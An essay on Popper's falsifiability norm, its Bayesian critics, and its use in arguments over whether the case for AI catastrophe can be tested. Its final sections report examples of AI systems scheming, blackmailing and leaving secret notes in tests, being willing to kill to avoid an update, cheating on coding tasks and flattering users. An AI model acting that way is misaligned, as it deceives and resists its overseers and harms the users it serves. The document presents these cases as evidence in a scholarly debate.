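# Popper's Falsifiability Norm in Debates on AI Risk and Interpretability

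## What Popper's norm of falsifiability requires

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Karl Popper (1902–1994), a Viennese philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics from 1946 to 1969, made falsifiability the mark of empirical science. He added the rule that people who propose a theory should then try to refute it. In his wider view, called critical rationalism, knowledge grows through conjecture and criticism, and favourable observations, however many, never give a theory the support that most people suppose they do. Critics of the argument that advanced AI will cause human extinction now call that argument unfalsifiable, and researchers who study the inside of neural networks make a similar criticism of work in their own field. They often use Popper's term without adopting his rule about trying to refute one's own theories.

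### Einstein's risk and Adler's thousand cases

In his lecture *Science*, which became the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) traced the idea of falsifiability to Vienna in 1919. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, as a young man he was briefly a Marxist, heard Einstein lecture on relativity, and volunteered in a clinic for deprived children run by the psychologist Alfred Adler. Popper once described to Adler a case that he did not find particularly Adlerian. Adler, who had never seen the child, explained it at once by his theory of inferiority feelings. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold.

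Popper imagined two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Freud can say that the first man suffers from repression and that the second has achieved sublimation, the redirection of a drive towards something socially valued. A follower of Adler can say that both men felt inferior, and that the first had to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that didn't fit both theories. Their admirers saw this as a strength, but Popper came to see it as a weakness, because an observation doesn't test a theory if the theory would fit any outcome.

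Einstein's theory of gravitation was different. It implied that the Sun's mass bends passing starlight, so that stars close to the Sun in the sky should appear to have moved slightly away from it. The Sun's glare normally hides such stars, but astronomers can photograph them during an eclipse, photograph the same stars again at night, and measure the difference. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. Popper was impressed by the risk in this prediction. The theory would have been refuted if the photographs had shown no shift, which is what everybody before Einstein would have expected. In a footnote to the lecture, Popper concedes that this account is a little too simple, because about half the effect also follows from classical physics if one treats light as a stream of projectiles. The measurement therefore had to distinguish the full shift from half of it.

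Popper concluded that a good theory forbids certain events, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. He held that confirmations count only when they come from risky predictions, which somebody ignorant of the theory would have expected to fail.

### The logic of refutation

Popper had already worked out the logic in a German book of 1934, which appeared in English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). Let H be a hypothesis and E an observation that H implies. Then:

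- H implies E; E fails; therefore H is false. This inference, which logicians call modus tollens, is valid.
- H implies E; E occurs; therefore H is true. This one is invalid, because other hypotheses may imply E as well.

One black swan contradicts "all swans are white", but a thousand white swans do not prove it. Popper's *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the book's opening chapter, bases his proposal on this asymmetry.

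The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists. A single sighting would verify "There is a white raven", but if the claim gives no place or date, no finite search can refute it, because the bird may be somewhere nobody has looked. Popper therefore classed bare existential claims as non-empirical. Scientists make such claims all the time, an objection he answered with the case of hafnium. Chemists had searched in vain for an element with atomic number 72 until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his atomic theory. An existence claim becomes refutable when it is joined to a theory of that sort or limited in space and time. For example, a visitor can check whether there are white ravens in the New York zoo this afternoon.

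Probability was a harder problem for Popper, and he admitted that it must seem fatal to his method. If a coin is fair, the probability of twenty heads in a row is about one in a million, which is small but not zero, so the run does not contradict the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Strictly speaking, no outcome contradicts a probability statement, and given enough time and randomness, one could explain even the law of gravity as a long series of coincidences. Popper's solution was for scientists to decide to treat extremely improbable outcomes as if the hypothesis had ruled them out, and to refuse to explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents.

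The choice of cut-off is then a matter of convention, although it hardly matters with large samples. For a million tosses of a fair coin, a cut-off of one in a thousand allows between 49.84 and 50.16 per cent heads, and a cut-off of one in a million allows between 49.76 and 50.24 per cent. With few trials, the choice determines whether the hypothesis is refuted. Twelve heads in twelve tosses refute fairness under the first cut-off but not under the second.

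### The rule against rescue

Logic alone cannot keep a theory open to refutation, because a determined defender can always say that the instrument was faulty, that the observer lied, or that some further assumption reconciles the theory with the evidence. Popper conceded that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced". In the chapter *Falsifiability* he therefore divided the norm into a logical criterion and a methodological rule. A theory meets the logical criterion if at least one possible observation report contradicts it. The methodological rule requires people to decide not to save a threatened theory by manoeuvres of this kind. In the lecture Popper added that they must agree beforehand which observations would refute it.

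Popper's rule allows a new auxiliary assumption if it makes the whole system more testable. He objects to one that merely restores agreement with the data, which is an ad hoc rescue. His example of an acceptable assumption is Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, which bars two electrons in an atom from sharing the same quantum state. As an ad hoc rescue, he cites George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that moving bodies contract, which explained why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had found no sign of the Earth's motion through the ether. Popper first wrote that the contraction hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences. In a later note to *Falsifiability*, he called this a mistake, credited the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum with the correction, and said only that the hypothesis was less testable than special relativity. If Popper could misjudge his own example, people in the middle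 of a dispute will not find ad hoc rescues easy to spot.

Popper also did not tell anyone to drop a theory at the first bad result. He considered a theory falsified only when a reproducible effect contradicted it, so a few stray observations were not enough. He thought some dogmatism was necessary, because people who give up a theory too easily may never find out that they were nearly right.

Popper called a theory's record of standing up to tests so far its corroboration. The severity of the tests counts for more than their number. "All crows are black" has far more favourable instances than Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron, yet Popper judged Millikan's value better corroborated because so precise a claim runs a greater risk of failing. He argued that corroboration is not a probability of truth. The claim "A and B" can never be more probable than "A" alone, so the more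 a theory asserts, the less probable it is, and a scientist who wanted high probability above all would assert as little as possible. Bayesians, who measure support in probabilities, dispute Popper's conclusion.

### Four complaints in one word

People who call a claim unfalsifiable may mean any of four things. The closest to Popper's definition is that no observation could count against it. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is a clear example, and Popper put psychoanalysis in the same class.

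Some people who call a theory unfalsifiable mean only that nobody can run the test yet. Norton (2025) notes in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* that string theory differs from existing physics only at extremely high energies, where acceptable tests are not feasible and may never be. This is a practical obstacle. Popper required that a statement be capable of being tested, not that anyone had already tested it, so a theory with definite consequences at unreachable energies meets his requirement.

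Vagueness is a different fault, which Popper illustrates with the astrologer who words a prophecy so loosely that it can hardly fail. A critic can ask for a more precise wording, and the reworded claim may well prove testable and false.

The remaining complaint is that the believer will not give the claim up. On Popper's reading, Marx's account of the coming social revolution made testable predictions that failed, and his followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. The early theory was falsifiable and false, and the fault lay in how its defenders responded. A case can also move from one complaint to another. Norton reports that Grünbaum argued at length that Freud's theories are testable and have failed their tests. If Grünbaum is right, Popper's leading example of an irrefutable theory belongs with Marxism instead.

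None of these complaints shows that a claim is false or meaningless. Popper protested for years against readers who took falsifiability for a test of meaning, since he thought meaningful statements could fall on either side of his criterion. An untestable idea can be true, and it can help science along. Atomism was speculation long before anybody could test it. Popper traced Newton's account of the tides to the astrologers' belief that the heavens influence events on Earth, and he thought this association with astrology had led Galileo to reject a lunar theory of the tides. He held that nearly all scientific theories began as myths. But someone who holds an untestable idea is not entitled to claim that empirical evidence supports it.

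### Where to put the blame

The best-known objection comes from the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. A hypothesis seldom implies an observation by itself. It needs auxiliary assumptions, A, about instruments, starting conditions and whatever else bears on the outcome. The inference is therefore:

(H and A) implies E; E fails; therefore H is false or A is false.

A failed prediction doesn't by itself show whether the theory or an accompanying assumption is wrong. Mercury's orbit departed slightly from what Newton's theory implied, given the known bodies in the solar system. Some astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was affecting the orbit. The same approach had worked in 1846, when oddities in the orbit of Uranus led to the discovery of Neptune. By Popper's standard, proposing Vulcan was acceptable because astronomers could look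 for a planet with a stated mass and orbit. Nobody found it, and Einstein's general theory of relativity then accounted for the anomaly.

Popper accepted that a failed prediction falsifies the whole system behind it, and wrote that often only the investigator's instinct suggests which part to change. Investigators may reasonably suspect a newly added hypothesis before older, well-corroborated ones, but the error may also lie in an assumption that looks too obvious to question, as the ordinary notion of simultaneity did before Einstein. As a safeguard, he held that every change produces a new system, which scientists must then test afresh. This advice is sensible, but it relies on judgement where the simple version of falsification relies on deduction, so opponents who distrust each other's judgement can disagree for a long time without either making a logical error.

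Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, built his own theory around this difficulty. He saw stakes beyond academia, recalling in *Science and Pseudoscience* that the Catholic Church excommunicated Copernicans and the Communist Party persecuted Mendelians. He appraised research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its adherents keep and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they may change. It is progressive while the changes yield novel predictions that later come true, and degenerating when they do not.

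A blog post, *Kuhn vs Popper; the philosophy of Lakatos* (2011), calls Lakatos's theory a more nuanced version of Popper's falsifiability, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* calls it a radical revision. Both descriptions are partly right. Lakatos's standard for changing a programme's protective belt is close to Popper's rule for auxiliary assumptions, but Lakatos also lets adherents deliberately shield the programme's core from refutation. He differs on timing too, since judging a programme requires a long record and a stagnant programme may recover. His theory sets no deadline by which adherents must abandon a programme, though a Popperian will want to know what observation would make them do so.

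### Norton's case against the criterion

Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, rejects falsifiability as a dividing line. He argues that it admits too much. Nineteenth-century flat-Earth books described a disc with the North Pole at its centre, which implies that the voyage between the southern tips of Africa and South America is far longer than on a globe, a claim sailors could check. Dowsing is also testable, and a German ministry funded a trial with 500 dowsers in 1986. He thinks the criterion also excludes too much, such as cosmologists' assumption that the universe is roughly uniform on a large enough scale. Irregularities persist on the largest scales cosmologists can probe, but if space is infinite, they can always appeal to a larger one. For Norton, good science differs from bad in the strength of its inductive support, which comes in degrees.

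Some of these examples don't count against Popper. He wrote that he was not asking when a theory is true or acceptable, so he can accept that the flat Earth theory is falsifiable. It has been refuted, and its defenders break the rule of conduct. On cosmology, a Popperian can reply that the assumption becomes testable once somebody names the scale, much as the claim about ravens did once somebody named the zoo. The examples do count against anyone who treats falsifiability as a merit, or its absence as enough to reject a claim. Norton still finds the word useful for diagnosis, since unfalsifiability can be a sign that a claim has lost contact with evidence or that its defenders are evading the evidence.

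An objection by the philosopher Wesley Salmon is harder to answer. Corroboration is a record of past tests, and on Popper's account it gives an engineer who relies on a well-tested theory no assurance that the theory will hold tomorrow. Popper replied that relying on well-tested theories is rational because no more rational course is open to us, but that the belief that they will keep succeeding has no theoretical justification. This reply offers little to someone who must act on a forecast and wants to know how strongly the evidence favours one outcome over another. Bayesians offer a measure of this, which Popper refused to do.

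## How Bayesians and Popper's followers disagree about testing

Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by a rule that takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. For two rival hypotheses H and K and an observation E, the rule in its odds form is:

P(H given E) / P(K given E) = [P(H) / P(K)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given K)]

The left side is the posterior odds, or how strongly someone should favour H over K after seeing E. The first bracket is the prior odds, or how strongly they favoured H over K before seeing E. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of E under H divided by its probability under K. Someone who starts at even odds and sees something four times as probable under H as under K should end at odds of 4 to 1 in favour of H. If the observation is equally probable under both, the odds don't change.

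### Popper's norm as a special case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality whose predictions about AI are disputed, holds that Popper's asymmetry between refutation and confirmation is a special case of Bayes' rule. Forrester's *Yudkowsky on Popper*, a hostile reply by a critical rationalist, quotes the argument at length. Suppose a theory gives some outcome a probability close to 1. If the outcome does not occur, that counts heavily against the theory, because the theory gave what did happen a tiny probability. In Yudkowsky's figures, an observation with a probability of 0.0001 per cent if the theory is true and 1 per cent if it is false counts against the theory by 10,000 to 1. If the outcome does occur, the theory may gain very little, since a rival may have predicted it too. Newton's theory made many successful predictions, but Einstein's theory accounted for them too. Yudkowsky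 concludes that refutation is much stronger than confirmation, but that Popper was wrong to deny that confirmation exists.

*Bayesian view of scientific virtues*, a page on Arbital, an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped to found, illustrates this with two early thinkers and a rock. Thag's theory is that rocks do what they want, which fits anything a rock might do. Thag sees this as a strength, as Adler's admirers did with Adler's theory. But the possible outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities must add up to 1, and a theory that fits three outcomes equally well can give each a probability of only one third. Grek's theory is that most things fall, so she puts 95 per cent on "down" and divides the rest equally between the other two.

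| Outcome | Grek's theory | Thag's theory | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock falls | 95% | 33.3% | about 3 to 1 for Grek |
| Rock flies up | 2.5% | 33.3% | about 13 to 1 for Thag |
| Something else | 2.5% | 33.3% | about 13 to 1 for Thag |

In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky compares probability to a lump of clay that a forecaster must divide among the possible outcomes. Grek wins by 3 to 1 when the rock falls because she took clay from the other outcomes, risking a heavy loss if one of them occurred. In these terms, an unfalsifiable theory spreads its clay so evenly that it can never win by much.

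Thag then tries to cheat by announcing, after the next rock falls, that his theory had given "down" a probability of 100 per cent. Grek suspects that he would have made the same claim for "up", but she can't prove it, so she proposes that everyone state their probabilities beforehand. This is the Bayesian case for advance prediction, which Arbital treats as a practical safeguard that matters less when anyone can calculate a theory's predictions. Astronomers already knew the shapes of the planets' orbits when Newton published, but his theory still deserved credit for them because anyone could derive the orbits from his laws.

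A further consequence concerns what can count as support at all. Before anybody looks, the probabilities must satisfy:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not-E) × P(H given not-E)

Present belief is therefore a weighted average of the two beliefs someone might hold after looking. If seeing E would raise the belief, not seeing E must lower it, because the two possible results must average to the present belief. Bayesians call this conservation of expected evidence. Suppose somebody gives Grek's and Thag's theories 50 per cent each. A falling rock, which on these figures has a probability of 64 per cent, raises Grek's theory to 74 per cent, and anything else lowers it to 7 per cent. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss balance exactly. If a man can only drown the child or try to save it, a follower of Adler therefore cannot count both actions as support for the theory.

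### Uranus and Mercury

Bayes' rule also offers an answer to the Duhem–Quine problem of whether to blame the theory or an auxiliary assumption when a prediction fails, by comparing combinations of the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that an astronomer in 1840 is 99 per cent sure of Newton's theory and, independently, 90 per cent sure that no unseen planet is disturbing Uranus. The astronomer then finds that Uranus is not where the two together predict. That rules out the combination of Newton and no unseen planet, which had a probability of 89.1 per cent. Newton with an unseen planet had 9.9 per cent, and the alternatives to Newton had 1 per cent. If these explain the anomaly equally well, the probability of Newton's theory falls from 99 to 91 per cent and that of no unseen planet falls from 90 to 8 per cent, so most of the blame goes to whichever belief was weaker to begin with.

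Arbital's account of the history emphasises rival theories. No alternative to Newton's theory predicted the position of Uranus any better, so the anomaly showed that something in the calculation had to change, but not what. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each calculated where an eighth planet should be, whereas a vague appeal to some unseen body would have spread the probability over many positions. For Mercury, a better rival eventually appeared. Einstein's equations, in their simplest form, yielded the unexplained 43 arcseconds a century in the turning of Mercury's orbit, which produced a huge likelihood ratio against Newton's theory. Any theory that replaces Einstein's will have to predict Mercury's orbit as well as his does, which rules out a return to Newton's.

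Forrester disputes this history. Newton's theory implies that moving a mass changes its gravitational pull everywhere at once, but special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. On his account, Einstein was trying to remove that contradiction, and most of the experimental evidence against Newton came later. Forrester also argues that critical rationalists count finding such a contradiction as one kind of criticism and experimental testing as another. Evidence did play some part, since Le Verrier had identified the anomaly in Mercury's orbit in 1859, but it had not been enough to make physicists give up Newton's theory.

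### Improbable theories and disputed priors

Popper objected that science prefers bold theories although they are less probable. Bayesians reply that a bold theory starts with a lower probability but can become more probable than its rivals if its predictions succeed. In another of Arbital's dialogues, Aristotle spreads his probability evenly over five possible readings of a stopwatch, 20 per cent each, while Galileo puts 90 per cent on a ball taking three seconds to fall from a tower. The ball takes three seconds, which favours Galileo's theory by 4.5 to 1. Aristotle still rejects the theory because he could have invented many formulas as complicated as Galileo's, and he sets the prior odds against it at about a million to one. Ten such results would be enough to overcome those odds.

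Popper's objection is still partly right. Galileo's law remains less probable than the modest claim that balls dropped from this tower take about three seconds to land, however many tests the law passes. Bayesians can reasonably answer that probability measures how far to trust a claim, and that scientists also want claims worth knowing. But in giving this answer, they accept Popper's point that high probability isn't the aim of science.

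Popper also argued that a universal law has a prior probability of zero. *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) explains why no evidence could then make the law more probable. If a law G implies E, then P(G given E) = P(G) / P(E), so observing E raises P(G) if it starts above zero but leaves it at zero otherwise. The rules of probability allow a nonzero prior, but a Bayesian who uses one has to explain where it came from.

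*Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) restates a later argument of Popper's that makes that demand more pressing. The hypotheses "all swans are white" and "all swans that anyone sees before tomorrow are white, and all the others are black" both imply that every swan on record is white, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record favours neither. The paper concludes that probabilistic induction is impossible. A more cautious conclusion is that, until someone sees a swan tomorrow, the preference for the sensible generalisation has to come entirely from the prior odds.

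Yudkowsky and other Bayesians build in that preference by penalising complexity, as Arbital's Aristotle does, but they have no agreed way to set the size of the penalty. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe the search for objectively correct priors as "an enterprise with an uninspiring track record". Yudkowsky also admits that nobody can know one part of the likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation if a theory is false, because nobody can survey every alternative. He does offer a way to check people's stated probabilities. If someone gives each of fifty separate events a two per cent chance, about one should happen. This check works for weather forecasters, but there is no such run of cases for a claim about human extinction.

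### The Popper–Miller argument

Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, went further and tried to show that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond it. They measured the support that evidence e gives to a hypothesis h by the change in probability, P(h given e) − P(h). The hypothesis h is logically equivalent to the conjunction of "h or e" and "h or not-e". Since e implies "h or e", Popper and Miller took "h or not-e" to be everything in h that goes beyond the evidence. The support for h is the sum of the support for these two parts. Leaving aside probabilities of 0 and 1, e always raises the probability of "h or e" and lowers the probability of "h or not-e".

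For example, suppose somebody thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, then tosses it and gets heads.

- "The coin has two heads" rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of 1/6.
- "The coin has two heads or the toss lands heads" rises from 3/4 to 1, a gain of 1/4.
- "The coin has two heads or the toss lands tails" falls from 3/4 to 2/3, a loss of 1/12.

The last statement becomes less probable because tails would have made it true whatever the coin was like, but the coin landed heads. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and prominent follower of Popper, told Walker in *Against Bayesianism* that he accepts Bayes' theorem. He uses the Popper–Miller argument to reject the theory of knowledge that Bayesians build on the theorem.

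Much of the dispute is about what "goes beyond the evidence" means. Let e be "this raven is black" and h be "the next raven is black". Most people would say that h itself goes beyond e, and e can certainly raise its probability. Popper and Miller look instead at "h or not-e", which amounts to "if this raven is black, so is the next". *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* points out that Popper and Miller sometimes allow purely inductive support only between statements so independent that if one is false, the other must be true. The two raven statements don't meet that condition, and neither would almost any ordinary prediction from experience.

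Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, disputes a different step. He constructs two cases in which the evidence e and the hypothesis h have the same logical relations, and the probability of "h or not-e" falls by 0.2. In the first case, the probability of "h or e" rises by 0.3, and that of the hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.6. In the second, "h or e" gains only 0.1, and the hypothesis falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Logical implication is all or nothing, so it cannot explain a difference in amount, and Eells concludes that some of the support for "h or e" is inductive. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) finds the theorem close to trivial. If the support for the two parts must add up to the support for the whole, and the part that the evidence implies gains more than the whole, then the support for the other part must be negative.

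The algebra is correct, but these replies seriously weaken the conclusion Popper and Miller drew from it. Some statisticians still think the result reveals a defect in Bayesian reasoning. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) proposes a non-Bayesian method under which "h or not-e" can gain support.

Whether or not the proof is sound, science without induction would look different from existing science. Norton observes in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* that the US National Academy of Sciences and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used inductive arguments throughout when defending evolutionary theory and climate science against sceptics.

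### Gelman's middle position

Gelman and Shalizi accept Bayesian calculation but reject the usual philosophy behind it. They think a statistician should fit a model with Bayesian methods, then look for where it fails by simulating data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data. If the real data would be very unusual among the simulations, the model has a fault. The prior is one of the assumptions being tested and need not express anyone's belief.

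Their example comes from Gelman's research on American voting. His team's first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect on votes everywhere. Graphs showed that this model didn't fit the survey data. When the researchers let the effect vary by state, they found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The revised model didn't fit data from the 2008 election, so they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

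Checking is necessary because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses someone has listed. If none of them is true, the calculation settles on those closest to the truth, which may still be far from it. Gelman and Shalizi also maintain that a theory can be in serious trouble before it has a rival. By the early twentieth century, anomalies such as Mercury's orbit and the photoelectric effect had shown that Newtonian physics needed modification, although relativity and quantum mechanics had yet to replace it.

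This position is a substantial concession to Popper. In the comments under his blog post *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation*, Gelman writes that it makes no sense to talk about the probability that a hypothesis is true. One reader objected that such probabilities are what Bayesian philosophers care about most. Researchers can use Gelman's method to expose a bad forecasting model, but not to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe.

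### Prophecy and prediction

Deutsch considers the concept of probability invalid wherever new knowledge will affect the outcome, according to *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, a summary of one of his talks. Someone forecasting energy supplies in 1900 could not have included nuclear power, because predicting the discovery would have required already having made it. Even a forecaster who knew nuclear power was coming might have predicted no global warming, because they would not have foreseen the movement against nuclear power. Deutsch adds that forecasts of such outcomes are biased towards bad outcomes.

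Deutsch calls these forecasts prophecy. In his view, a legitimate prediction follows from a good explanation, one that is hard to change while still explaining the facts. Astronomers can therefore calculate the chance that something from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years. When Walker asked him about the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, which includes the risk from AI, Deutsch said that people should not use such numbers to set priorities. Brett Hall, who presents Deutsch's ideas in a podcast, takes the stricter view that all predictions involving people are prophecies. This would include a probability of AI catastrophe, since it depends on what researchers will discover and how people will respond.

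In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani replies to Hall as a fellow admirer of Popper. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict that growth scientifically, so nobody can predict the future course of history. Masrani points out that this conclusion doesn't cover every prediction about people. Popper himself gave examples of testable social claims, such as "You cannot have full employment without inflation."

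One of Masrani's arguments is weak. He says that if all predictions about people were bound to be wrong, one could reverse them and be right, but Hall need only mean that no method makes such predictions reliable. A better argument is that Popper wanted political institutions that make it easy to detect and remove bad policies, and nobody can detect a failed policy without some expectation of what it should have achieved.

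Masrani contrasts two forecasts by Javier Milei, the economist who became Argentina's president in 2023. Milei wrote that if the government lifted currency controls without a strong boost to confidence, inflation could reach about 150 per cent in a good case and 450 per cent in a bad one. Masrani accepts this as a prediction because people can check whether the conditions held and what followed. He places Milei's undated forecast of a technological singularity among the claims about the course of history that Popper ruled out.

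By that standard, an undated warning that AI will destroy humanity is prophecy, while a claim about what a specific kind of system will do under stated conditions and by a stated date is not. Deutsch's standard would also allow a forecast of catastrophe that followed from a good explanation of how AI systems behave. The argument from unpredictable knowledge also applies to optimists, since nobody can foresee whether researchers will discover the necessary safeguards in time.

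## Whether the case for AI catastrophe can be refuted

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm he co-founded. In it, he asked people who fear AI what would falsify their hypothesis, and complained that they had no real answer. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he also accused them of belonging to "apocalypse cults". His firm invests in AI companies and could lose money from the restrictions these people want.

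Matthew Barnett, then working on AI forecasting, made a more careful version of the charge in 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, had announced a campaign to persuade governments to shut down frontier AI development. Barnett wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80 per cent unless there was a global pause, while he put it below 20 per cent. He argued that a model good enough to justify their confidence should also yield new predictions about the years before the catastrophe, and that MIRI's researchers rarely offered any.

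By November 2025 Barnett had co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that sells AI developers training tasks and aims to automate work. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Mechanize would have little business left if governments followed the book's advice. MIRI, which raises money from donors, has a stake in the dispute too. The critics' argument has to stand or fall on its premises:

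1. A theory that confidently predicts AI catastrophe should also predict something distinctive about the AI systems that come first.
2. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no such predictions.
3. A theory that nobody can test deserves little belief.

### Predicting the end but not the path

Yudkowsky replies to the demand for earlier predictions by saying that endpoints can be easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this a cop-out, while other commenters defended it with examples. Climate scientists can say something about 2100 although nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead. Chemists can often predict the stable products of a reaction whose intermediate stages they can hardly observe. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, but the chance that it survives an hour is one in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion. Someone who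 cannot guess the next move of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can still be sure that it will win.

These examples show that a theory can leave many details of the path open, but not that it can leave everything open. The law that governs the single atom also implies that half of a large sample will decay in the first minute. One commenter noted that a climate forecast for 2100 almost always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say beforehand where it will appear in the sky, though not what colour it will be. Confidence in Stockfish rests on a long record of computers beating people at chess.

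Barnett also objected that the chess comparison assumes all humans are on one side and all AIs on the other, that only one side can win, and that the AI wants to win. The comparison doesn't specify whether winning means killing everyone or merely ending up with more resources.

Flight is a better example for Yudkowsky's side. Leonardo da Vinci inferred from birds that people could one day fly, long before anyone knew what a working aircraft would look like. Barnett accepted this kind of reasoning for the claims that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but not for a probability of catastrophe above 80 per cent. A probability that high needs an account of why things would go wrong, and such an account should have consequences for earlier systems.

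The critics can therefore reasonably expect some predictions, but they can't choose which ones. Those predictions may also fail to distinguish the two sides. One commenter expected, as plenty of optimists did, that a fairly safe AI able to do many office jobs would arrive before any deadly one. He doubted that being right about this would make anyone take his fears more seriously.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had pressed Yudkowsky on a similar point in 2021. Yudkowsky relied on expected utility theory, in which an agent scores possible outcomes and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted score. Ngo asked what successful advance predictions had come from treating this as a deep theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was holding an abstraction to a standard meant for empirical theories such as Newton's. He thought people should not judge calculus by whether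 it produces something valuable, as they were supposed to judge alchemists. They should instead ask how anyone knows that a real system resembles the abstraction.

Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was definite enough to apply outside the artificial cases theorists had defined it for. He compared it to cultural evolution, a real phenomenon for which "evolution" may be more of a suggestive metaphor than a theory. He used advance predictions to tell a theory from a metaphor, since people can stretch a metaphor to cover whatever has already happened.

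John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, then offered a prediction about bacteria, which can often convert one nutrient into another and back again. If they use resources efficiently, it should be possible to assign each substance a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its products. Wentworth allowed for exceptions where the cell was doing something else useful, but said that an exception with no such explanation would count heavily against the theory. This allowance meets Popper's condition for an acceptable auxiliary assumption, because biologists can look for the missing explanation. Whether companies' training methods produce AI systems that pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears is a separate claim that needs its own tests.

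Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason for thinking that early tests cannot settle the matter. They argue that an AI is at first too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, but that past some point it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only before that point, and the methods must then work after it on the first attempt.

Barnett and colleagues answer that most technologies develop gradually. They expect AI systems to pass through a middle stage in which the systems, like Microsoft, are neither easy to shut down nor able to take over the world, and developers can find and correct faults. They add that OpenAI's language models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and fixed them.

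Their reply gives a good reason to expect opportunities to learn, but it doesn't show that lessons from weaker systems will carry over to much stronger ones. Researchers can partly test whether they do. The one-try argument gains support if safety methods that work on one generation of models repeatedly fail on the next, and it loses some if those methods keep working as models become better able to resist them. The last step, to much stronger systems, would remain untested, but every general theory has instances that nobody has tested.

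### Alien drives or human ones

The book's online supplement does discuss existing systems. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI that deeply wants to be helpful from one with stranger drives that merely coincide with helpfulness under ordinary conditions. Both would behave well most of the time, so the evidence has to come from unusual situations. They offer six lines of evidence for what they call alien drives:

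- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed in tests, including by blackmail, and left itself secret notes.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models from several companies showed, or acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
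- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions and suicidal thoughts.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They conclude that a theory of "human drives" fits each case better than a theory of alien drives.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the alien theory with the view that AIs are easy to make nice, while Barnett and colleagues compare it with the view that AIs have picked up human motives. The figures below use the blackmail case to show why the choice of rival matters. They are invented for illustration and start from equal belief in all three explanations.

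| Explanation | Belief before | Probability of blackmail in the test | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien drives | 33% | 60% | 46% |
| Human drives | 33% | 60% | 46% |
| Niceness is easy to instil | 33% | 10% | 8% |

On these figures, the blackmail is six times as likely under alien drives as under easy niceness, but equally likely under alien and human drives, so it gives no reason to prefer either of those two. To show that it favours human drives, Barnett and colleagues would have to argue that blackmail was more likely on their theory than on the alien one. A human precedent isn't enough, because an AI with alien aims might also use blackmail if it worked.

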